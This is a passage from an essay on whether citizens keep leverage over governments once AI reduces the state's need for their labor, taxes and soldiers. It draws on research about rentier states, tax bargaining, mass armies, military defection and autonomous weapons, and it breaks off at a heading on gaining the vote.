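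In Palestine, much of the Zionist movement had set out to build an economy on Jewish labor, so it needed land more than it needed Palestinian workers. After Israel occupied the West Bank and Gaza in 1967, many Palestinians there took jobs in Israel. Younis thought this partial inclusion strengthened the uprising that began in 1987. But these workers were a small part of Israel's labor force, and during the 1990s Israel restricted their entry and brought in workers from other countries. South African employers had no comparable substitute for most of their workers.

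The comparison supports the idea that dependence gives people leverage when they are organized and hard to replace. It cannot show how much dependence mattered, because the cases differ in other important ways. Black South Africans were a large majority seeking equal rights within one state, and their government faced international sanctions. The main Palestinian movement came to seek a separate state, and strikes could not easily settle the territorial dispute this involved.

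### Why states built schools

Mass schooling is a more direct test of implicit pressure. In *Das Human-Kapital* (2006), the economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued that states built schools because industry needed skilled workers. As industry used more machinery, owners gained more from educated workers. No single firm wanted to pay for schooling when the pupils could later work for a competitor, so owners had reason to support public schools. Galor and Moav examined British MPs' votes on the Education Act of 1902 and found more support among MPs from areas with skill-intensive industries.

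The political scientist Agustina Paglayan disputes this explanation, at least for primary schools. Using data on 109 countries over 200 years, *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) shows that state-controlled primary schooling appeared, on average, about a century before democracy. In three quarters of the countries that democratized, most children already had access to primary school before democracy, and democratization had little or no average effect on enrollment.

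That finding alone does not refute Galor and Moav, because autocrats may want skilled workers too. Paglayan also argues, in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), that governments expanded schooling after internal conflict to teach children to obey. Chile, for example, built up primary education after a civil war in 1859. Prussia had made schooling compulsory in 1763, when it had very little industry that could have needed educated workers.

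Acemoglu and Robinson's own evidence is mixed on this question. In England, the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900, after many working men had gained the vote. But in France, primary enrollment rose from 51 to 68 percent under the Second Empire, before democracy was secure.

Each explanation could be right about different schools. Paglayan's evidence is strongest for early primary education, while the 1902 act dealt largely with secondary schooling, at a time when industry needed workers with more skill. If she is right, states built the first mass schools because they depended more on obedience than on skilled labor. They would still want obedience in an automated economy, but schools might no longer be the cheapest way to get it.

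### Unsettled causes

Moritz von Knebel's review *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) tries to identify what caused democracy to judge how AI might affect it. It groups the reasons rulers shared power into three: economic growth that made societies more equal, the need for mass armies and the taxes to fund them, and the growing value of educated workers. In the second and third, rulers depended on their people.

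Von Knebel considers it unlikely that fear of revolt was the main cause, largely because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is a weak test, because a crowd can paralyze a capital without many guns, and Aidt and Jensen's evidence concerns how elites responded to revolutions, whatever weapons people had. The review also sets revolutions aside and focuses on transitions that rulers started or assisted, partly on the grounds that these were more common and lasted longer. That choice makes it more likely to find that democracy served rulers' needs.

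The political scientist Daniel Treisman examined every democratization since 1800 in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) and reached a very different conclusion. He found that theories of deliberate choice, including those about preventing revolution and motivating soldiers, might explain up to about a third of cases. In more than two thirds, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that weakened their grip on power. The two accounts overlap, since a ruler can start a reform and then lose control of it. But if Treisman is right, neither a need for workers nor a calculated response to unrest explains most of the decisions that led to democracy. Pressure from below might still explain why those mistakes weakened rulers so much.

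Other researchers give the leading role to different groups. *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996* (Kurzman and Leahey 2004) emphasizes intellectuals, while *Inequality and Democratic Survival* (Ansell and Samuels 2015) emphasizes competition between economic elites. *Democratization During the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman 2016) argues that theories based on wealth or inequality often neglect the political steps between those conditions and democratization, especially people's capacity to organize.

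Von Knebel also distinguishes why democracies arose from why they survived. They may have lasted because they outperformed dictatorships, growing faster economically, doing better in war and using information better. One estimate in the review is that democratization raises income per person by about 20 percent. Voting rights that strikes or riots helped to win could therefore survive even if strikes and riots lost their force, provided democracy kept these other advantages. Von Knebel expects AI to weaken several of them too, but acknowledges that it is hard to generalize from the history of modern democracy because it is so recent and its possible causes are hard to separate.

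## Taxpayers and governments that can do without them

Governments need people's money as well as their labor, and many historians think this need helped parliaments develop in Europe. If they are right, a government that can fund itself with oil revenue has less reason to answer to its people. The same could be true of a government that funded itself with revenue from AI.

### How a tax bargain works

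A tax bargain begins with a ruler who needs more money, usually for a war. The ruler can take it by force, but collectors are expensive, and people who expect to lose their wealth will hide it, move it abroad or produce less. Some would pay willingly if they could help decide how to spend the money. The ruler therefore gives them a say, often through an assembly, and they pay more than the ruler could have taken by force.

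Suppose a king can seize 20 from his merchants but has to spend 10 of it on collectors. The merchants offer to pay 40 if they can spend half of it on harbors and courts, which are worth 30 to them. The king ends up with 20 instead of 10, and the merchants are 10 worse off than with no tax, instead of 20.

When taxpayers bargain with governments, as when workers bargain over wages, the terms depend on each side's alternatives. Robert Bates and Donald Lien argued in 1985 that people get better bargains when their wealth is easier to move. A merchant who can sail away with his silver is therefore in a stronger position than a farmer who would have to leave his fields behind. *On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) traces the best-known statement of this bargain, "no taxation without representation", to a Boston clergyman in 1750.

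Taxpayers may no longer be able to bargain this way. *Public Resources and Accountability* (Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites an objection by the political scientist Michael Herb, who thinks the mechanism belongs to medieval and early modern times, when assemblies helped to collect taxes and their members could negotiate as a group. Today, employers often deduct income tax before paying their employees, so most employees have little chance to withhold it.

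Taxes also put implicit pressure on governments, without any bargaining. A government that takes a third of everyone's earnings has a reason to help people earn more, even if nobody can evade the tax. That reason would disappear if people earned nothing.

### Rentier states and the "intelligence curse"

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state, one that gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' earnings. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a 1987 book. A rentier state does not need to bargain with taxpayers, and it can use its oil money to keep people content or under control.

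In the example, oil can discourage the king from bargaining with the merchants because sharing power would put the oil money at risk. Suppose he found oil worth 50 a year. A bargain would still bring him an extra 10, but merchants who had a say over taxes would probably demand one over the oil too. If they took half of it, he would lose 25 to gain 10, so he would do better to refuse. He would still bargain if the oil were worth less than 20.

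The "intelligence curse", an idea from 2025, extends rentier theory to AI. Its proponents argue that states and companies invest in people largely because they get a return in taxes and profits. If AI did most of the work, states would rely on taxes from AI companies, and spending on schools or unemployment benefits would no longer pay for itself. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the state would have no economic reason to fund the schools.

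Proponents expect this curse to be worse than the one oil brings. Oil runs out, so even oil states have some reason to develop other industries. They also still need people to run the government and the army. AI could keep improving and take over those jobs too. Proponents see two main ways to avoid the curse: institutions strong enough to share the revenue, as in Norway, and an economy in which many people still earn a living.

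But oil states have treated their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as the sultan of Oman did.

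Proponents of the intelligence curse accept this explanation but doubt that it offers much hope, because a ruler can withdraw such benefits later and they expect surveillance and armed drones to make revolt harder. Oman's government did not need its people's taxes, but it still had a reason to keep them alive and reasonably content. The proponents' forecast for autocracies therefore depends on AI making revolt harder as well as replacing taxpayers.

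### Does oil hinder democracy?

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) is the most influential statistical test of rentier theory. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Ross found that oil-rich countries were less democratic than others, after accounting for factors such as income. This was also true outside the Middle East, and other minerals had a similar effect.

Ross tested three explanations for why oil might hinder democracy and found at least limited support for each. Governments may use low taxes and patronage to reduce demands for democracy, as rentier theory holds. They may spend oil money on security forces. Or growth based on oil may fail to bring the social changes, such as more education, that tend to produce democracy. Only the first explanation concerns the need for taxes. If oil matters mainly because it pays for repression, any large income, including tax revenue,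 could have the same effect.

As with serfdom, comparing countries can mislead here. A weak state might rely on oil because it can't collect taxes. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800. They found that when a country came to rely more on natural resources, it was no more likely to lose its democracy or to remain an autocracy. The finding became well known after they published it in 2011.

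Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found that oil had strongly hindered democracy since about 1980. They attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of oil revenue depends on who receives it, which fits rentier theory well. But oil prices also rose steeply in the 1970s, so governments received a larger share of a larger total. It is hard to tell how much each change mattered.

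The effect also varies by region. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbors, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratize if they had oil. A 2014 meta-analysis by Anar Ahmadov, which combined many earlier studies, found that more oil generally went with less democracy, but that the relationship varied by region. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti reported in 2019 that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

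There is fairly good evidence that oil has helped autocracies last since about 1980, but much weaker evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies. The record of oil states is therefore less alarming for established democracies than the intelligence curse suggests, although none of those states could also replace their workers.

### Taxes and windfalls in local government

Comparing towns within one country avoids many of these problems, because the towns share a constitution and much of their history. *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez 2016) compares towns in Colombia, where they receive both property taxes and oil royalties. A national agency updates the register of property values in different towns at different times, which sharply raises the tax they collect. Royalties rise and fall with the world price of oil. Neither change depends much on the mayor's performance,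 so Martínez could compare how towns used each kind of money between 2005 and 2011.

Extra property tax revenue increased school enrollment and improved water quality. The same amount in oil royalties had almost no effect, at most a tenth as large, even though the law reserved royalties for basic services such as these. More royalties also made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute the mayor and remove them from office.

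Gadenne (2016), in *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?*, found a similar contrast in Brazil. One program helped towns modernize their tax offices, and each real invested eventually raised annual tax revenue by about one real. Participating towns ended up with 4 to 5 percent more classrooms and slightly better school buildings. Federal grants of the same size had no effect on schools, although towns were equally free to spend them as they chose. Gadenne estimated the two effects mostly from different sets of towns, but found the same pattern in the small group that experienced both.

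The towns in these studies didn't depend heavily on their taxpayers. In Colombia, taxes supplied only about 13 percent of the average town's revenue, and mayors could not run for immediate reelection. A more likely explanation seems to be that people paid closer attention when the money came from them. Gadenne found some evidence for this, since the gap between taxes and grants was smaller in towns with a local radio station, where people could more easily learn about the budget. Better information might therefore partly replace taxes in holding governments to account, which would matter a great deal if most people stopped paying taxes.

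*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) tested the bargain more directly in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government began its first citywide campaign to collect property tax and randomly chose which of 356 neighborhoods its collectors would visit. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. It also made residents about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or hand in an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31 percent. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time.

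People on the tax register were more likely to participate, but people who paid the tax were no more likely to participate than people who did not. This suggests that people were bargaining before they paid. At the meetings, many offered to pay in return for better services. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel thinks bargaining explains the results best, although the campaign also convinced people that the government was more capable than they had thought.

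The Congo study measured what citizens demanded, but not whether the government provided it. It also concerned a new tax in a place where almost everyone could refuse to pay. According to ICTD, a research center on taxation in poorer countries, three quarters of those at the meetings were men, so even a successful bargain might have left many people out.

If taxation is a bargain, people should also pay more once they have a say. In Sierra Leone, researchers let citizens help set a local budget by mobile phone. According to IGC's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?*, this increased the government's legitimacy, but only supporters of the governing party paid more tax.

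### Whether people care more about their own money

Several experiments have tested whether taxpayers watch a government more closely than people who only benefit from its oil or aid. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) describes one with 1,863 people in a district of Indonesia. Some paid a simulated tax and learned how much of the local budget came from taxes, while the others learned how much came from oil, gas and central government. In the first group, 81 percent wanted to know more about how the district spent its money, compared with 76 percent in the second. But 78 percent of each group sent a postcard rating the government when given the chance.

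In laboratory games in Uganda, Martin found that taxing people made them 12 percent more willing to punish a leader who kept too much money. The increase was 30 percent among those with the most experience of paying taxes. Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it.

In the largest test, De la Cuesta and colleagues told national samples of Ghanaians and Ugandans about government money from taxes, oil or aid, then invited them to sign petitions and donate to groups that monitor spending. Roughly half took action, with no difference between the three sources. More than 500 members of parliament in the two countries also saw little difference between them. The researchers suggest that many people already feel that oil and aid money belongs to them, and that people don't see how much they pay in sales taxes.

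De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Owning It*, then tried to create this feeling of ownership. In their game, a leader split 10 units of money with a citizen, who stated in advance the smallest share they would accept. If the leader offered less, the citizen paid 1 unit to make the leader lose 4. Citizens who had paid a tax into the fund demanded about 0.4 units more. Telling citizens that half the fund was their own share of Uganda's oil or aid money had about the same effect, though they never held the money. Telling them only that oil belonged to all Ugandans made no difference.

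This suggests that people could learn to defend their claim to money they never earned. Outside the laboratory, the researchers used a national survey to explain what each household could have bought with its share of the oil or aid money. People felt more ownership afterward, but on average they did no more to hold the government to account.

Alvarado and colleagues had even less success in Peruvian villages that receive fees from mining companies. They strengthened people's sense of ownership over tax money only slightly, and could not strengthen it over the mining fees. People said they were more willing to monitor the government, but they took no action that demanded more of them.

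In these experiments, paying taxes seems to make people slightly more attentive, though not everywhere. Losing that attention would not be a disaster by itself. If taxes matter a great deal to accountability, it is probably because governments need the money.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway and Alaska are the most encouraging examples of governments with large oil incomes. By 2025 Norway's oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each resident. Under a rule that parliament adopted in 2001 and later tightened, governments should spend no more from the fund than its expected return, now estimated at about 3 percent a year. Parliament could change the rule but has largely kept to it so far.

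When Norway discovered oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy for decades, with a capable civil service, reliable courts and an active press. Its experience fits the evidence that established democracies can cope with oil. Norwegian towns also seem to spend windfalls fairly well. Martínez cites a finding by Lars-Erik Borge and colleagues that extra income from hydropower made the towns less wasteful than extra income from other sources did.

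Norway still depends on its workers. Oil provides only about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and Norwegians pay high taxes on what they earn and buy. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall, but not how one would behave if it no longer needed taxpayers.

Alaska comes closer to doing without taxpayers, because it abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. Since 1976 its constitution has required it to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund. Nearly every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings since 1982. Residents came to regard the dividend as theirs. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to help balance its budget, 83 percent said no.

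After oil prices collapsed in 2014, Alaska faced a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the Permanent Fund dividend, which reduced it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 per person. Residents paid no state income tax that they could withhold in protest. A strike would have done little damage to the fund, because its money was invested all over the world, but residents could still go to court and vote.

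State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law guaranteed the full payment. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that the legislature had to approve the dividend each year like any other spending and that the governor could veto it. Voters seemed to have more success. Walker abandoned his campaign for reelection in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore full dividends.

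Dunleavy could not keep that promise, because the legislature would not pay for it. Full dividends would have required deep cuts to services, new taxes or larger withdrawals from the fund. When he cut funding for the state university and other services in 2019, opponents started a campaign to recall him, and he reversed some of the cuts. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025.

Alaskans therefore kept considerable influence over their politicians without paying them an income tax. They lost part of the dividend mainly because they also wanted schools and other services, and the state could not afford everything. But Alaska is part of a much larger country that taxes its workers and protects their right to vote, so the state government could not have abolished elections to avoid the consequences of cutting the dividend.

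### How AI revenue differs from oil

Oil states usually own their oil, whereas private companies own most advanced AI. A government that lived on taxes from those companies would still depend on them, and by Bates and Lien's reasoning, the companies rather than the public would bargain for a say in how it governed. The danger for the public would come more from the companies' influence than from a government that needed nobody. If the state owned the AI systems itself, it would be closer to an oil monarchy.

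AI companies can also move more easily than oil fields. A data center is hard to relocate, but a company can choose where to build the next one. It can also transfer ownership of its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and record its profits there. This would give the companies more bargaining power and make it harder for governments to collect revenue from AI than from oil.

Governments can tax oil heavily because it often sells for far more than it costs to extract. AI companies can charge well above their costs only while customers lack good alternatives. If many companies offered similar systems, prices would fall and most of the benefit would go to users. Governments would then have less profit to tax and might tax the use of AI instead.

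### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. They reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can collect by taxing work:

*maximum labor tax revenue ÷ GDP = labor share ÷ (1 + ε × labor share)*

Here ε measures how strongly people cut back taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 1 and workers receive half of national income, the limit is a third of GDP. If their share falls to a tenth, the limit is about 9 percent. A government in that position would need another source of revenue.

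The token tax would be a percentage of what users pay. Each country would collect the tax on AI that people used there, even if the model ran abroad. This would make it harder for companies to avoid tax by moving their profits and give poorer countries a share of the revenue. The cloud companies that run the models would check how many tokens each customer used. If that failed, they could charge a standard rate based on average use or, as a last resort, inspect the system from the inside. Irwin and colleagues have not solved the problem of people who run models on their own computers.

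They recommend taxing only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no token tax on that work. The exemption has a respectable economic rationale, but it would leave untaxed much of the automation that would reduce the government's revenue from taxes on wages.

Irwin and colleagues also want governments to act before they lose their incentive to look after people. They base this partly on rentier states, and write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The more serious problem is that a token tax might pay for public services without giving people any leverage over the government. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* that taxes hidden in prices may provoke far fewer demands than taxes people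 pay directly. A token tax would probably be hidden in prices.

Even a highly visible token tax would not make people indispensable to the government if their money came from it. A state that gave each person $100 and collected $10 of it in tax would save $90 per person by giving them nothing.

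## Soldiers, police and officials who can refuse

A government that does not need its people's taxes still needs some of those people to carry out its orders. They can refuse openly, desert or work slowly, so a ruler has to keep enough of them willing to obey.

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. They held the government buildings, but many senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and officials at the central bank would not give him money without an authorized signature. Unions called a general strike, and Kapp gave up within days.

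A ruler may need far fewer people to control a country than its economy needs as workers. If 20,000 soldiers can control a country of 20 million, everyone else has leverage over the ruler only if some of those soldiers are unwilling to hurt them.

### Taxes and conscription by consent

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European states grew largely out of preparing for war. Rulers built bureaucracies to collect money, supplies and recruits. When people resisted, rulers often used force, but they also bargained, and Tilly thought many rights began in those bargains.

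The political scientist Margaret Levi explained why force alone is a poor way to collect taxes. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), she called taxpaying "quasi-voluntary" because most people choose to pay, but they know the state punishes evaders it catches. They keep paying if they trust the government to keep its promises and believe that others are paying too. Her *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997) applied similar reasoning to military service.

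Conscription in France failed Levi's test of fairness until 1872, because a wealthy man could pay someone else to serve for him. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, use her reasoning to explain why states that wanted very large armies ended such exemptions, since people serve more willingly if they think everyone has to.

Levi's argument depends on enforcement being expensive. A government that could cheaply check every tax return and find every deserter would need much less goodwill.

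### Mass armies and the vote

In *Forged Through Fire* (2017), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argue that modern democracy came from wars that required both money and large numbers of men. Elites shared power when they could not defeat a foreign threat without ordinary people. *Democracy Is Dependent on War*, Brooks's review of the book, describes its main cases. Athens relied on thousands of commoners to row its warships, and gave them political power. Medieval lords fought with small forces of heavy cavalry and gave peasants almost nothing. Gunpowder made large infantries useful again, but kings who could pay soldiers with plunder from the Americas still had little reason to offer anyone a vote.

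The book's modern examples are more striking. Sweden introduced universal conscription at the start of the twentieth century and gave all men the vote within a decade. Britain began conscription in 1916 and adopted universal male suffrage in 1918. The theory also fits some of the history of race in the United States. According to NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, the American military recruited Black soldiers actively only midway through the Second World War, when it was desperately short of men, and Black voters became increasingly valued afterward.

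Onorato and colleagues studied when states raised mass armies, using the size of 13 great powers' forces between 1600 and 2000, and concluded that railways mattered most. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because it could not carry enough food or find enough nearby. After 1859, when France first made significant military use of trains, wartime armies were on average about two million men larger, and the share of the population in uniform rose by about two percentage points. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, made no clear difference across these countries.

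These dates fit poorly with Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's argument. France gave all men the vote in 1848, before the era of the mass army. Britain relied on volunteers until 1916, by which time about 60 percent of its men could already vote. War may have helped the remaining British men get the vote, but it cannot explain why most already had it. Onorato and colleagues did find that the share of people in uniform was a little over one percentage point higher in democracies. That could mean that states gave people rights to make them fight, or that people with rights were more willing to fight.

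Mass armies declined after about 1970, as missiles and other precision weapons let states strike from a distance. The share of people in uniform during wars fell back to roughly its level before the railways, although there were few great-power wars to measure it by. Democracy still spread through much of the world in the 1980s and 1990s, when it should have started to retreat if it had depended mainly on mass armies. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it stopped drafting. This is evidence against a purely military theory but not against the dependence thesis as a whole, because both states still needed those people as workers and taxpayers.

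Taxes on the rich followed the rise and fall of mass armies more closely than the right to vote did. Scheve and Stasavage argued that when a state conscripts men to fight, people demand that it also "conscript" the wealth of those who stay at home. In their research on two centuries of inheritance taxes, mass war explained high rates better than the spread of the vote did. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. It was 70 percent in 1980 and 28 percent by 1988, fifteen years after the draft ended. The expense of war could also explain the rise, and much else had changed by the 1980s, so the end of the draft is only one possible cause of the fall. Still, the contrast suggests that a right such as the vote may be more likely than a favorable tax policy to outlast the need for soldiers.

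### Dictatorships with mass armies

Many states raised mass armies without becoming democracies. Russia introduced regular conscription in 1705 and made it universal in 1874, under a tsar who answered to no parliament. Japan adopted universal conscription in 1873 but did not give all men the vote until 1925, and within about a decade of that, military leaders dominated its government. Chinese law has provided for universal conscription since 1953, and the country has not held a competitive national election in that time.

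According to Brooks, Ferejohn and Rosenbluth answer that coercion and propaganda were sometimes enough to prevent democracy. That is true, but it weakens the theory, because we still can't tell in advance when they will be enough. Onorato and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that soldiers may want equal treatment more than elections. Chinese peasants fought for the Communists in the 1940s while land reform was abolishing their landlords' privileges.

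Soldiers may also have nowhere better to go. A Soviet soldier who deserted in 1942 risked execution by his own side, and his family faced a murderous occupation if Germany won. Stalin urgently needed millions of such men but had to give them very little in return. Like serfs, they gained no leverage from being needed, because refusing was worse than obeying.

Still, a dictator who raises a mass army arms people who have little reason to be loyal to him. In early 1917, soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, refused to keep firing on crowds and joined them. The tsar abdicated within a week.

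### How often armies refuse to fire

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful protests had overwhelmed the police and a dictator needed the army to stay in power. They recorded whether the army attacked the protesters, staged a coup, or shifted its loyalty by staying in barracks or backing the opposition. The counts below come from their list of cases.

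| What the army did | Crises | Leader gone within a year | Democracy within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Shifted its loyalty | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Armies turned against the dictator in just over half of these crises. Democracy followed in 80 percent of cases where the army shifted its loyalty and in 26 percent where it attacked. Some of this gap probably exists because officers abandon rulers who are about to fall anyway. Coups removed the leader every time but usually produced another dictatorship. In Egypt, the generals who pushed out Hosni Mubarak in 2011 took control of the transition, and in 2013 they overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi.

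Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success.

But security forces defected in only about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of the successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that where these forces stayed broadly obedient, civilian officials may have changed sides instead, as in several of the European revolutions of 1989.

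They had expected peaceful protest to make defections more likely, but found no significant effect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, think earlier studies lumped together different kinds of disloyalty. In their data, peaceful campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticize the regime or withdraw their support. Soldiers were more likely to desert or switch sides when the opposition was violent. This makes sense because a soldier facing an unarmed crowd can refuse to shoot without having to flee.

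Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns* finds that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen since 2001. In the eight crises that Croissant and colleagues recorded from 2011 to 2014, only Tunisia's army shifted its loyalty without staging a coup.

### Manila, February 1986

Ferdinand Marcos had ruled the Philippines for twenty years when he called an early election for February 7, 1986. Two days after the vote, about thirty computer technicians working on the official count walked out, saying the published totals did not match their figures. Marcos declared victory over Corazon Aquino anyway.

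On February 22, the defense minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and a senior general, Fidel Ramos, turned against Marcos and barricaded themselves in two military camps in Manila. Officers close to Enrile had been planning a coup, and he feared arrest. They had only a few hundred soldiers, and the army could easily have crushed them that night. Cardinal Jaime Sin asked people over Catholic radio to go and protect the rebels, and hundreds of thousands filled the avenue outside.

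Marines arrived in armored vehicles the next day. People knelt and prayed in front of them, and the marines turned back. On February 24, Colonel Braulio Balbas had artillery aimed at the rebel camp and received repeated orders to fire. He stalled by saying he was still positioning his guns. Helicopter crews sent against the camp landed inside it and joined the rebels. Marcos fled the country the following day.

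The marines held back because obeying would have meant killing priests, nuns and families at close range for a president who looked likely to lose, not because they needed the crowd's work or taxes. Marcos had filled the senior ranks with loyalists, but this did not help him when lower-ranking officers hesitated.

The soldiers did not reliably serve the public afterward, either. Aquino's government survived a series of coup attempts, some by officers who had helped bring her to power.

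### Choosing soldiers who will obey

Rulers know that soldiers can refuse, so they take precautions. The most effective in Croissant and colleagues' data was filling the army with people from the ruler's own ethnic group, sect or region. Armies attacked protesters in 11 of the 17 crises where the ruler had done this, and in 8 of the other 23. In Bahrain, the Sunni royal family recruited Sunnis from abroad to control a mostly Shia population, and in 2011 these forces put down the protests.

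Soldiers with a record of abuses also had more to fear from a new government. Armies with a troubling human-rights record attacked in 14 of 25 crises, and other armies did so in 5 of 15. The makeup of the crowd mattered less than one might hope, since most movements were broad and diverse, both among those that armies attacked and among those they spared.

The evidence is mixed on whether setting up rival forces to watch the army keeps it loyal. In the crises above, only 12 of the 28 dictators who did so got the army to defend them. But in a 2020 study by Christoph Dworschak, as reported by Peace Science Digest, dividing forces into specialized branches cut the estimated likelihood of defection from 76 percent with minimal specialization to 14 percent with a moderate amount.

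### Fewer people to persuade

Automation could give rulers a more reliable way to avoid refusals, by reducing the number of people who have to obey. Suppose a ruler needs ten army units to clear a capital, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is:

*0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35*

If machines replace eight of the units, the chance rises to 0.9², or 81 percent. Real soldiers watch one another, so refusals tend to cluster and the difference might be smaller. But a small force is easier to select and pay. The $1 million that would give 10,000 soldiers a bonus of $100 each would give 100 operators $10,000 each.

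Each remaining person would matter more. A technician who could disable a whole fleet of drones would have far more power than an infantryman. That might restrain a ruler, but the technician could also use that power to demand money or help a rival take over. In the Philippines, the attack stopped only because many people who had relatives and neighbors in the crowd hesitated. A few operators who lived apart from everyone else might not hesitate.

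Ferejohn worries about defense as well as repression. NYU Law quotes him saying that professional armies and automated warfare "make ordinary people less important to defending the homeland". The same reasoning applies to officials. If software ran the payment system, central bank staff could insist on a signature only if someone had designed the software to require one.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, so those people kept some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. But North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, partly because it kept feeding the army. Rulers have long been able to neglect most people if they looked after those with weapons, and automation would let them look after fewer people.

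### Autonomous weapons at the end of 2026

No government can yet replace its army or police with machines. Activists say armed drones that can strike targets on their own have already been used in a few conflicts, but not widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

Even a drone that chooses its own targets needs people to build, arm, transport and repair it, and commanders to decide where to send it. By the US Air Force's count in 2011, keeping one remotely piloted Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, including those who analyzed its video. Newer drones can be much simpler, and AI could take over much of the analysis, but supply and maintenance still take a lot of physical work. But most of these people never face a crowd, so they may find it easier to keep working during a crackdown than Balbas's gunners would have.

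Repression also involves much more than shooting people. Police have to search homes, make arrests and guard prisoners, and drones are poorly suited to these tasks. A government that could only watch people and kill them might deter a revolt, but it would have trouble running a country.

On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

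The convention is also poorly suited to protecting protesters, because it covers armed conflicts, including civil wars, but not riots and similar unrest. A new agreement under it could cover such unrest only if governments chose to include it. A rule that a human must control each weapon also would not determine how many people a ruler needs. One officer supervising a hundred drones might satisfy the rule, and the ruler would then need only one willing officer to do the work of a hundred.

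## Votes and legal rights for people who do no paid work

Elected politicians depend on people for votes as well as for work, taxes and obedience. They need votes because the law requires them, and the law does not let a party replace its voters with machines. If elections are enough to make governments responsive, people could still have power over the state even if they lost all their economic value.

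Suppose a governor can build roads in two counties with 10,000 adults each. In one, 6,000 people vote. In the other, only 600 do, because officials keep most residents off the register. If a new road wins over one voter in twenty, it brings the governor 300 votes in the first county and 30 in the second. If a court then opens the register and 4,000 people vote in the second county, a road there would bring 200. These gains are the same whether or not the residents have jobs.

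The best tests are cases where people gained or lost the vote while their economic role stayed much the same.

### Gaining the vote

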